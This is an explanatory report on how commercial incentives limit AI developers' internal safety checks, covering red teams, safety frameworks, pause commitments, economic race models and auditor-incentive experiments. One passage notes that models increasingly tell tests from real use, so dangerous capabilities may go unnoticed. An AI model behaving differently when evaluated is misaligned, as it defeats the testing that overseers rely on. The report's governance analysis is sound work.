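# AI developers' commercial incentives and the limits of internal safety mechanisms

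## What internal safety mechanisms do, and where commercial incentives enter

AI developers, the companies that train and release advanced AI models, check their own models for danger. They pay people to attack a model before its release. Their staff measure whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Since September 2023, a growing number of developers have also published policies on what they will do if a model has such abilities. Most of this activity is voluntary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025, while only a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of the practices into law.

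AI developers sell the same models they check for safety. Releasing a model early brings in customers and investors, and the developer may bear only part of the damage if the model causes harm. People who study AI governance therefore disagree about how much internal checks can achieve when a worrying finding conflicts with a profitable launch.

### The mechanisms

An internal safety mechanism is any safety check that the developer itself sets up, pays for and can change. The most familiar kind is the red team, a group of people who attack or misuse a system on purpose to find its failures before others do. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes a 2023 US executive order that describes this work as structured testing, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. The red team produces a list of failures, such as a series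 of prompts that gets past a model's refusals. Managers then decide whether to fix them, and whether to hold the launch in the meantime.

A safety team is a standing group of employees who design tests for dangerous capabilities, build safeguards and write up the evidence before a release. It produces a report or a recommendation. The developer decides whether the team exists and how it is organized, so OpenAI could keep or disband its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained.

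Internal auditors check a company's claims or practices against a standard. They are employees or contractors who report to the board of directors instead of to the managers whose work they examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish three things such auditors could examine: the model, for instance whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how it behaves; the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring; and governance, including who may override a decision to stop a release. They found little evidence that anyone yet gives AI developers assurance about governance. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that auditors could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, but warned that senior management can capture them.

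A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks set thresholds for these capabilities. OpenAI, for example, sets its "High" level for biology at the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and requires safeguards before it releases such a model. Some frameworks include a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not in place. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained conditions for halting a release, eight contained conditions for halting development, and all twelve provided for their own revision.

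The last mechanism is the board, which can in principle overrule management. Directors rarely run tests themselves, so they depend on reports from executives or auditors.

Each of these mechanisms produces a finding, whether a failure, a score or an opinion. Executives, and occasionally directors, decide what to do about it.

### One model from training to release

A hypothetical developer has just finished training a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, and a rival will probably launch something comparable in six weeks. Commercial incentives can affect four things before the release: what the developer tests and for how long, how it interprets an ambiguous result, who can block the release, and whether the company can rewrite the rule governing release.

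The safety team begins by drawing up a test plan, and each week of testing shortens the developer's lead over its rival by a week. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases come roughly 110 days apart, so an extra month of testing would use up more than a quarter of that interval. They also judge that audits of the model itself interfere most with releases, and audits of governance least. If so, the pressure to cut back is strongest on the checks that examine the danger most directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, go further, arguing that developers scope evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch, when they should be looking for as many failures as possible. They infer this from developers'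 incentives and a catalogue of incidents, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of test plans drawn up with and without a deadline would be.

The written rules don't specify how thoroughly a model must be tested. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company runs automated tests on every covered model, but it conducts the costlier "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies and expert red-teaming, when an internal advisory group wants more evidence. Outside evaluation depends on whether the company thinks a release warrants it and whether such evaluation is "available and feasible".

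In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China doing red-teaming or closely related work and found that organizational resistance and inertia hindered this work. Drawing on earlier research, they add that red-teaming can become a formality and that organizations have a reputational reason to keep its results quiet. The sample is small, more than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience, and only some worked inside technology companies.

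Suppose the imaginary model scores just below the biology threshold, and the expert reviewers disagree about the score. Such results are common and are getting harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability may go unnoticed before release. OpenAI's framework leaves the decision to "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A serious framework probably can't avoid relying on judgment, but a wish to launch can influence that judgment without anyone falsifying anything.

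Developers sometimes err on the side of caution when they are unsure how dangerous a model is. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In biology, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Those companies still released the models, so the cases show developers paying for safeguards but do not show what they would do if cancelling the launch were the only adequate response.

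The file then goes to those who can refuse approval. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision, and may accept any remaining risk. The chief executive or delegate can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

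Other companies differ in detail. In METR's comparison, senior executives have the final say at Microsoft and Amazon, the chief scientist has it at Cohere, and the board or its risk committee has it at the Korean company Naver. So at most of these firms, the person who hears the safety team's doubts is also responsible for revenue. That person can delay a launch faster than any committee could, but the safety team cannot delay one itself.

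When a rule clearly forbids a release, the developer can obey the rule or amend it. Anthropic's amendments have extended to its commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy, of September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with version 3.0 of what it calls a "voluntary framework". The new text separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to commit to following the recommendations on its own. Its stated reason is a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one careful developer paused while the rest went on. By July 2026 the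 policy had gone through nine versions.

OpenAI has a narrower clause to similar effect. If a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it judges that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise, says publicly that it is doing so, and stays more protective than the rival. Both companies have a respectable argument for keeping their rules open to change, since the science of testing is young and a fixed rule would preserve its early mistakes. Companies can also revise their rules after a scare. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra neared the critical threshold. The main check on abuse is publicity. Anthropic needs its board's approval for a change and publishes a log of differences.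 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, provides for publishing material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. Neither company's document gives outsiders the power to prevent a change.

### Detection and consequence

Red teams and evaluations can alert a company to a problem, but the company has something to lose by ignoring it only if there are consequences, such as fines, lawsuits, departing customers or legally binding orders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) attributes much of the present shortfall to a lack of such consequences. It says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

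In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker. The share of harm borne is the fraction of the damage from a failure that the developer bears through liability, fines, lost customers or lost reputation. An example with invented numbers shows why this share matters. Under OpenAI's governance framework, a risk is severe if it involves a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, so suppose the possible damage is $1 billion. Releasing the model now carries a 5 percent chance of the incident. Three more months of work would cut that chance to 1 percent but cost the developer $20 million in profit.

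Waiting prevents, on average, 4 percent of $1 billion, or $40 million of damage. Leaving aside what users lose by the delay, that is worth $20 million. But a developer that bears a quarter of the harm saves only $10 million by waiting, and releases. In general it waits when

s × d × H > G

where s is the share of harm borne, d the reduction in the chance of failure, H the size of the harm and G the profit that delay would cost. Here s would have to exceed one half.

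If the red team finds that the chance of failure is 15 percent instead of 5, waiting would prevent $140 million of expected damage. The developer's quarter share of that is $35 million, so it waits. The finding changes the decision by raising the estimate of danger, while s stays the same. At a share of 5 percent, waiting would save the developer only $7 million, and it would launch. This calculation omits rivals and other complications that formal models include, and it treats the company as caring only about money. Executives who care about harm to strangers will act as though their share were larger, but outsiders cannot tell from a balance sheet how much larger.

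### The claim and the case against it

The strong form of the claim is that internal mechanisms cannot change a developer's incentives. A company can defund, overrule or rewrite any internal check it sets up, so the check constrains the company only as far as the company allows. Williams and Scurrell come close to this claim when they call self-evaluation "structurally incapable of ensuring safety".

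A reasonable objection is that people read written findings and can respond to them. Anthropic commits to showing its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. It also publishes safety goals, hoping to force through work that it admits can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities. If staff resign or customers leave when a company breaks a public promise, then making the promise gives the company more reason to keep it. The effect may be slight, but any effect would contradict the strong form of the argument.

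The weak form is that internal mechanisms alter decisions only where the developer already bears the harm. This fits the calculation above, and it is consistent with red teams being very useful against failures that would embarrass the company or drive off its customers. It predicts that internal mechanisms will do little to prevent harm to strangers, or harm that nobody can trace to its source. An internal finding that led a developer to give up serious money to prevent such harm would count against it. Routine repairs are weaker evidence, because a repair usually costs far less than a cancelled launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes, for example, that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

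A counterargument to both forms is that safety sells. Businesses do not want a model that leaks their data or misleads their clients, and Bengio and colleagues observe that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and hold back adoption. On this view, the developer already bears much of the harm, so it has a commercial reason to fund red-teaming. The argument is strong for faults that customers encounter in daily use. It is weaker where buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, and the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) found that companies' safety commitments were difficult to verify from outside. It is weakest for the catastrophes that the frameworks chiefly address, because the victims of an engineered disease, for example, may not be the developer's customers.

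Economic models can show which assumptions lead a developer to cut corners, but not whether those assumptions hold for real developers. Experiments on auditors can isolate the effect of letting the audited party choose and pay the auditor, though most were done in industries far from AI. The histories of other industries cover decades and include real disasters, but their products, such as aircraft, differ from language models in many ways. Ratings of AI companies' practices mainly measure what the companies disclose. Individual release decisions are the most direct evidence because they show what a developer did when safety meant giving something up, but outsiders learn of only some of them, often from the company itself. The texts of laws, liability rules and insurance policies show what penalties are possible, while evidence on how developers respond to them has only begun to accumulate.

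## Economic models of a developer's choice between safety and speed

### One developer deciding alone

Suppose a developer can release a new model now or spend three more months making it safer. In this invented example, the delay would cost the company $300 million in profit and cut the chance of a $50 billion harm from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. On average, the delay prevents $750 million of harm (1.5 percent of $50 billion), so society gains much more than the company loses.

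A developer that would pay for 10 percent of the harm releases, because waiting would save it only $75 million and cost it $300 million. At 80 percent, waiting would save it $600 million, so it waits. The threshold is 40 percent, because 40 percent of $750 million equals the cost of the delay. In the inequality s × d × H > G, this threshold is s = G / (d × H).

The share of the harm a developer bears also determines how alarming a red team's findings must be to change its decision. For society as a whole, this delay is worth its $300 million cost if it cuts the chance of harm by at least 0.6 percentage points. A developer bearing 80 percent of the harm needs a cut of at least 0.75 points, which is nearly the same standard, while one bearing 10 percent needs 6 points. If the red team's evidence points to a cut of 3 points, the public would badly want the second developer to delay, but that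 developer still makes more money by releasing.

Safety staff can also lower G, the profit lost to the delay. If they find a safeguard that achieves the same risk reduction for $50 million instead of $300 million, even the developer with a 10 percent share will adopt it, because it saves $75 million. Internal checks can therefore make caution cheap enough for a company with weak incentives to choose it, which is one reason to doubt the strong claim that they change nothing.

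The calculation assumes that the company knows the probabilities and that it bears the same share of the harm however large the harm is. That share probably falls for the largest disasters, since a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. Most of the economic literature on AI safety also includes competitors in the model.

### Adding rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of an AI race among n teams. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster.

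Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill largely decides the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e times the safety level. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes its own project more dangerous by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at a safety level of µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

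Armstrong and colleagues solved two further cases, in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. With µ = 2 and maximum enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it lowers the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. Knowledge of capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous too, because a team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, has a reason to take more risks. Reducing enmity between teams makes the race much safer. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from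 60 percent to 20 percent.

In this model, a disaster wipes out the winner's whole payoff, so the winner is not shifting the harm onto others. Teams still cut corners on safety because they want to win. Making developers bear more of the harm may therefore not stop them from cutting corners if being first is valuable enough.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate how much each of two incentives contributes to the speed of AI development. Each lab bears only part of the danger its speed adds, and each improves its odds of a commercial prize by arriving early. In the model, three labs compete to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets one pace for all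 three to maximize their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent.

The gap comes from how large a safety gain a lab requires before it accepts another month of delay. Under the common rule, labs accept the month if it lowers the cumulative hazard (roughly, the total danger over the whole period) by 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab requires 8.3 points, of which impatience accounts for 0.25, danger that falls on the other labs for 0.5, and the prize for the remaining 7.5. If each lab counted all the danger its own research creates but still competed for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 33 percent. If the prize stopped depending on speed, the chance would fall to 12 percent, even with each lab still ignoring most of the danger it creates.

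Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that labs would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore shows how strongly the prize would have to attract labs to explain such a race, but it isn't evidence that the prize attracts real labs that strongly. The labs in the model also earn nothing from customers during the race, and their common rule ignores losses to the public.

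Some behavioral evidence supports the race models' account of competition. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and that they responded to their opponent's previous actions. This resembles the case in which teams know only their own capability and the weak ones take the risks. However, participants in a stylized game do not answer to customers, regulators or colleagues, so the experiment is weak evidence of how strong the effect would be in a company.

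### When rivals can hold back together

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the conditions for solving the kind of collective action problem that Anthropic later gave as its reason for not committing to pause alone. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI at the time. In the paper, a company "cooperates" if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, even if it competes hard on everything else.

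Let p be the probability a company assigns to its rival being careful. Let A be the company's payoff if both are careful, B if it is careful and the rival is not, C if it cuts corners while the rival is careful, and D if both cut corners. Being careful pays when

p × A + (1 − p) × B > p × C + (1 − p) × D

Five changes make this more likely to hold: more trust (a higher p), a larger reward for mutual care (a higher A), a smaller loss from being careful alone (a higher B), a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival (a lower C), and a worse outcome when everyone cuts corners (a lower D). With invented payoffs of A = 10, B = 2, C = 8 and D = 4, a company needs to believe that its rival is at least 50 percent likely to be careful. A fine of 1 for cutting corners lowers C to 7 and D to 3, which reduces the required probability to 25 percent. A modest penalty can therefore partly substitute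 for trust. If C exceeds A and D exceeds B, no amount of trust is enough in a single encounter. Either the payoffs have to change or the companies have to expect to meet again.

Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most likely explanation was that regulation, liability and customers already make those companies bear the cost of failures. They expected all three to work less well for AI because buyers and regulators struggle to judge how safe a complex model is, many of the victims will be third parties, and companies can move to countries with looser rules.

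Their argument depends on a first-mover advantage, which they acknowledged might not exist. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also admitted that cooperation in practice comes in degrees, and that companies may be unable to tell whether a rival is keeping its word.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two profit-maximizing firms that interact repeatedly would slow down without a government making them. Each firm continually chooses how fast to advance its capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

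The outcome depends on the size of that risk. When it is low, firms race because the extra profit outweighs the danger. When it is high, the firms cannot both keep racing all the time, because the leader would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival did not. In between, either racing or restraint can last, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one numerical example from this middle range, two evenly matched firms that both keep to the safe pace each earn 0.40 per unit of current profit, against 0.345 if both race. A firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340, and loses by slowing first even though both firms would be better off if both slowed.

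Of the race models, this one gives the most reason to expect voluntary restraint, largely because it assumes that a disaster would destroy the firms' own profits. Firms therefore have a strong selfish reason to avoid one. The risk of an AI-assisted attack that killed many people but left the developer in business would give firms much less reason to hold back.

Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. In their analysis, a firm that can develop an AI model in secret for months can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive and restraint harder to sustain. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, so knowing more can only make them more willing to gamble, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and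 retaliate. Real developers release AI models every few months and study one another's closely, which favors Fudenberg and Koh's model and the case for openness about internal capabilities. A company that learns it is slightly behind may still speed up, as the participants in the experiment did.

### Customers who pay for safety

The race models mostly treat safety as a cost that brings in no revenue. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) instead considers a developer that sells a model to businesses that lose money when it misbehaves. In Tsoy's example, competing travel agencies use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency will therefore pay more for a safer model, so the developer can profit from safety even if it bears none of the cost of accidents itself.

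The model has four steps. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each business over the price of access. Each business then decides how much further safety training to do with its own data, and finally the businesses compete for consumers. More training lowers the accident rate, with diminishing returns.

More competition between the businesses can raise or lower the total amount of safety training, depending on how many businesses there are and how similar their products are. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others. The industry gains nothing when customers switch agencies, so competing agencies spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profit. But competition also shrinks their profits, which lowers the return on making each sale safer.

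The developer, by contrast, may spend too little on safety, because its safety work benefits every customer but bargaining leaves it with only part of that benefit. The agencies might all be better off if they jointly paid for more safety work, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

Tsoy then compared three kinds of intervention:

- **Auditing** against a minimum standard raises safety investment if the standard is above what the market would produce. A very strict standard can make the model unprofitable and drive the developer or its customers out.
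- **Fines** for accidents raise the value of preventing them. They need no public money, but they also reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI.
- **Subsidies** raise both safety investment and profits, at public expense. They have to go to the right party. While businesses are still doing their own safety training, subsidizing the developer mostly changes who does the work, and only a subsidy to the businesses raises the total.

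In the paper's model, if a regulator shifts some of the liability that business customers already carry to the developer, safety investment stays the same because the developer passes the cost back through higher prices. New liability can increase investment if training can prevent the accidents in question. Investment therefore depends on how much of the harm the developer and its customers bear in total, more than on how they divide it.

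Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, where commercial demand for safety is weakest. The model also assumes that extra safety training never makes a product less useful and that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. Within those limits, it explains well why developers invest heavily in stopping AI models from insulting customers or inventing refund policies.

### Auditors who need a reason to look

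Enforcement depends on detecting unsafe behavior, and the people who detect it also respond to incentives. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a government that wants private auditors to examine AI companies but can't tell good auditors from bad ones.

An auditor can do good work, which requires expensive tools and skilled staff and leaves it with a net loss of 1 for each company it audits, or do poor work and break even. In the main simulations, a good auditor catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time and a poor one never does. Companies can see how good their auditor is before deciding how to behave, and some will be careful only if the auditor is good.

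Paying auditors a bounty for every unsafe company they catch does not keep companies safe for long. Once an auditor has invested in good tools, companies act safely, so the auditor catches no one and collects no bounty. Left with its loss of 1, the auditor stops investing in quality, and the companies go back to cutting corners on safety.

Bova et al. propose paying every auditor in advance and taking the money back if the auditor fails to catch an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, a good auditor whose clients behave keeps the money and ends up only 0.2 ahead, while a poor auditor whose clients misbehave loses the payment and ends up with nothing. When Bova et al. simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that gradually imitated their more successful peers, the bounty had almost no effect, but the refundable payment made good auditing common in the situations where companies would otherwise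 take risks that were bad for the group. Good auditing did not become universal, because auditors sometimes grew complacent after a period of good behavior.

Bova et al. also simulated a government that inspected companies itself with the same 60 percent detection rate. Government inspection deterred more unsafe development than private auditing, but it also slowed companies down when the risks were too low to justify the delay. Private auditors caused less of this delay because they stopped investing where audits could not change behavior. Whether that is an advantage depends on how dangerous AI is. Bova et al. found that the case for spending more on auditors grew much stronger when the model included harms to the public that companies did not expect to bear.

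Under the proposal, the government can take back a payment only if it finds out that an auditor missed something. That is feasible for faults that come to light in ordinary use, but for an AI model that could help cause a rare catastrophe, the first proof of a missed danger might be the catastrophe itself. The economic model also assumes, oddly, that companies can recognize a good auditor while the government cannot, although companies do see much more of an auditor's work.

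Bova et al. distinguish their failed bounty from the "bug bounties" that technology companies offer to outsiders who report security flaws. Bug bounties work well partly because the company is paying for help and suffers no penalty when someone finds a flaw. If a regulator punished companies for flaws found through their own bounty programs, the incentives could resemble those of the failed scheme.

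### Which companies stay at the frontier

These models all take the competitors as given, but some critics of corporate self-governance argue that competition also determines which developers survive. Training a frontier model requires enormous amounts of computing power, which only large technology companies and investors can finance, and they want a return. A developer that might withhold a finished model out of concern for the public is a worse investment than one that would release it, so money, chips and eventually researchers move to the less scrupulous company. On this view, even a developer founded to promote safety has to maximize profit or drop out of the race, and its internal policies will last only until they become expensive.

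The main reply is that commitments are hard to break. A company that breaks one loses the trust of employees, business partners and regulators, and may face claims that it misled customers or shareholders. Large organizations also find it easier to set up teams and procedures than to dismantle them. And investors have put billions into AI companies with capped profits or a legal duty to consider the public benefit, so a company can attract capital without pursuing profit single-mindedly.

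Both sides of this dispute fit into the single developer's inequality. If breaking a promise to delay would cost the company K, it waits when

s × d × H + K > G

In the opening example, the developer with a 10 percent share saves $75 million by waiting but loses $300 million in profit. It keeps its promise if breaking it would cost more than $225 million in departures, lawsuits and lost trust. The selection argument is, in effect, that G is far larger than it looks, because a company that delays can also lose its funding. Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause shows that K can be low enough for a company to break a prominent promise, though we can't infer the usual size of K from one case.

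The strong version of the selection argument also requires that falling behind be nearly fatal. It is less damaging than that in Gan's model, which gives the contest a large role. A lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, and one of the rivals wins it the other 45 percent. Established companies with large profits from other products can also probably exercise more restraint than a start-up that must raise money every year.

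A related argument is that safety research done outside the companies can displace their own. Suppose a developer funds safety work up to the point where another dollar would no longer pay for itself. If a charity then produces similar work for free, the developer can cut its own budget, and the total hardly changes. Outside work may also weaken the public alarm that pushes companies and governments to act, because it makes failures rarer and less visible. People who make this argument favor funding work that companies would not otherwise do, such as ambitious long-term research, policy advocacy and methods for verifying treaties.

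Tsoy's model contains the same effect. Each business aims for a certain level of safety and does whatever work the developer has left undone to reach it, so extra work by the developer replaces the businesses' work until it passes that level. But if outsiders make safety training cheaper rather than doing it for the companies, businesses that do their own training aim for a higher level, and total safety rises. Gan's results also suggest that displacement is only partial. When safety research becomes more productive, racing labs speed up, but this cancels only 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk. Outside research can therefore add a good deal of safety, especially if it makes safety work cheaper.

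### What each model predicts would change behavior

The models recommend different remedies because they locate the problem in different places.

| Model | What would make developers more careful | Assumption that most needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Single developer | A larger share of the harm, cheaper safeguards, or a sufficiently alarming finding | The company can estimate the danger |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Less enmity, usually fewer teams, and technology that rewards skill over risk-taking | One winner takes the whole prize |
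| Gan | A limit on speed that binds every lab, or immediate publication of all capability research | Arriving early wins a valuable prize |
| Askell and colleagues | More trust, and penalties for cutting corners | Companies can tell whether rivals are being careful |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Faster safety progress and less secrecy about internal models | A disaster would end the developers' own profits |
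| Tsoy | Minimum standards, fines or well-aimed subsidies | Customers bear the cost of accidents |
| Bova et al. | Paying auditors unless they miss unsafe behavior | The government learns of missed failures |

In practice, Tsoy's and Gan's models differ most on the effect of audits. In Tsoy's model, an enforced standard never lowers safety investment as long as companies stay in the market. In Gan's, forcing every lab to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 percent to 25 percent makes each step less dangerous, and the labs respond by racing faster. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 54 percent, compared with 6 percent under a common speed limit. Gan therefore expects little effect on the pace of development from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 under which six AI and chip companies accepted safety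 audits but no speed limit. The companies in Tsoy's model are not racing toward a finish line, so they cannot respond to extra safety by moving faster. Which model better fits an actual audit regime depends on whether developers treat a good safety result as permission to move sooner to the next, more dangerous AI system.

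## Field and laboratory experiments on auditors' incentives

Most industries use an auditee-pays arrangement, in which the company under audit chooses and pays its outside auditor. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, so audit reports are likely to favor the client. Measuring this bias requires a second, independent reading of the same facts, which a group of economists obtained for factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

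### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires an audit firm, whose staff visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The rules limit a firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the regulator disqualify firms that file false reports. But plants were paying only about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, when the visits and laboratory work for a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

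*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator's cooperation. The sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010, new rules applied to 233 randomly chosen plants, while the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

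| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20 percent |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

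The colleges' staff carried out back-checks unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same spots. The researchers expected these changes to depend on one another. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately, and back-checks would do little while plants could still rehire lenient auditors. The accuracy payment also avoids the flaw that Bova et al. identified in bounties, which pay a good auditor nothing once its clients comply. Auditors in Gujarat earned the top fee by matching the back-checks, regardless of how much the plants polluted.

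The researchers also had the colleges back-check some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors, to see how auditors behaved without these incentives. Those auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particulate matter (fine particles and droplets in the air), while 59 percent of the back-check readings exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 percent fell just under the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant.

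The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some cheating probably continued, since auditors still reported 39 percent of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks. Better firms joining the scheme can't explain the improvement, because several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied.

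About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the top 1 percent of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest, which had been far above the limit.

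The regulator's penalties offer a good explanation for this pattern. A plant that cares only about money cleans up if

r × q × F > C

where r is the chance that the regulator learns of the violation, q the chance that it then imposes a severe penalty, F the cost of that penalty and C the cost of cleaning up. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant less than 50 percent over a limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10 percent of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, the figure was over 70 percent.

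Suppose that honest audits raise r from 0.2 to 0.8 (invented numbers). The expected penalty then rises by at least 0.42F for the most polluting plants but by at most 0.06F for mild offenders, who may still find it cheaper to pollute. Truthful reporting made plants bear more of the harm they caused, but mainly where the regulator was willing to act on the reports.

The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't isolate the effect of taking the choice of auditor away from the plant. There is some separate evidence that the accuracy payments had an effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the payments began, although something else could have changed then. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and had a benefit of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. They also warn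 that the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

### Inspecting more often

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also tested more frequent government inspections. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they doubled the inspection rate at one group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance at those plants rose only slightly.

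Their explanation is that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The extra inspections, which were assigned at random, found fewer extreme violators. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

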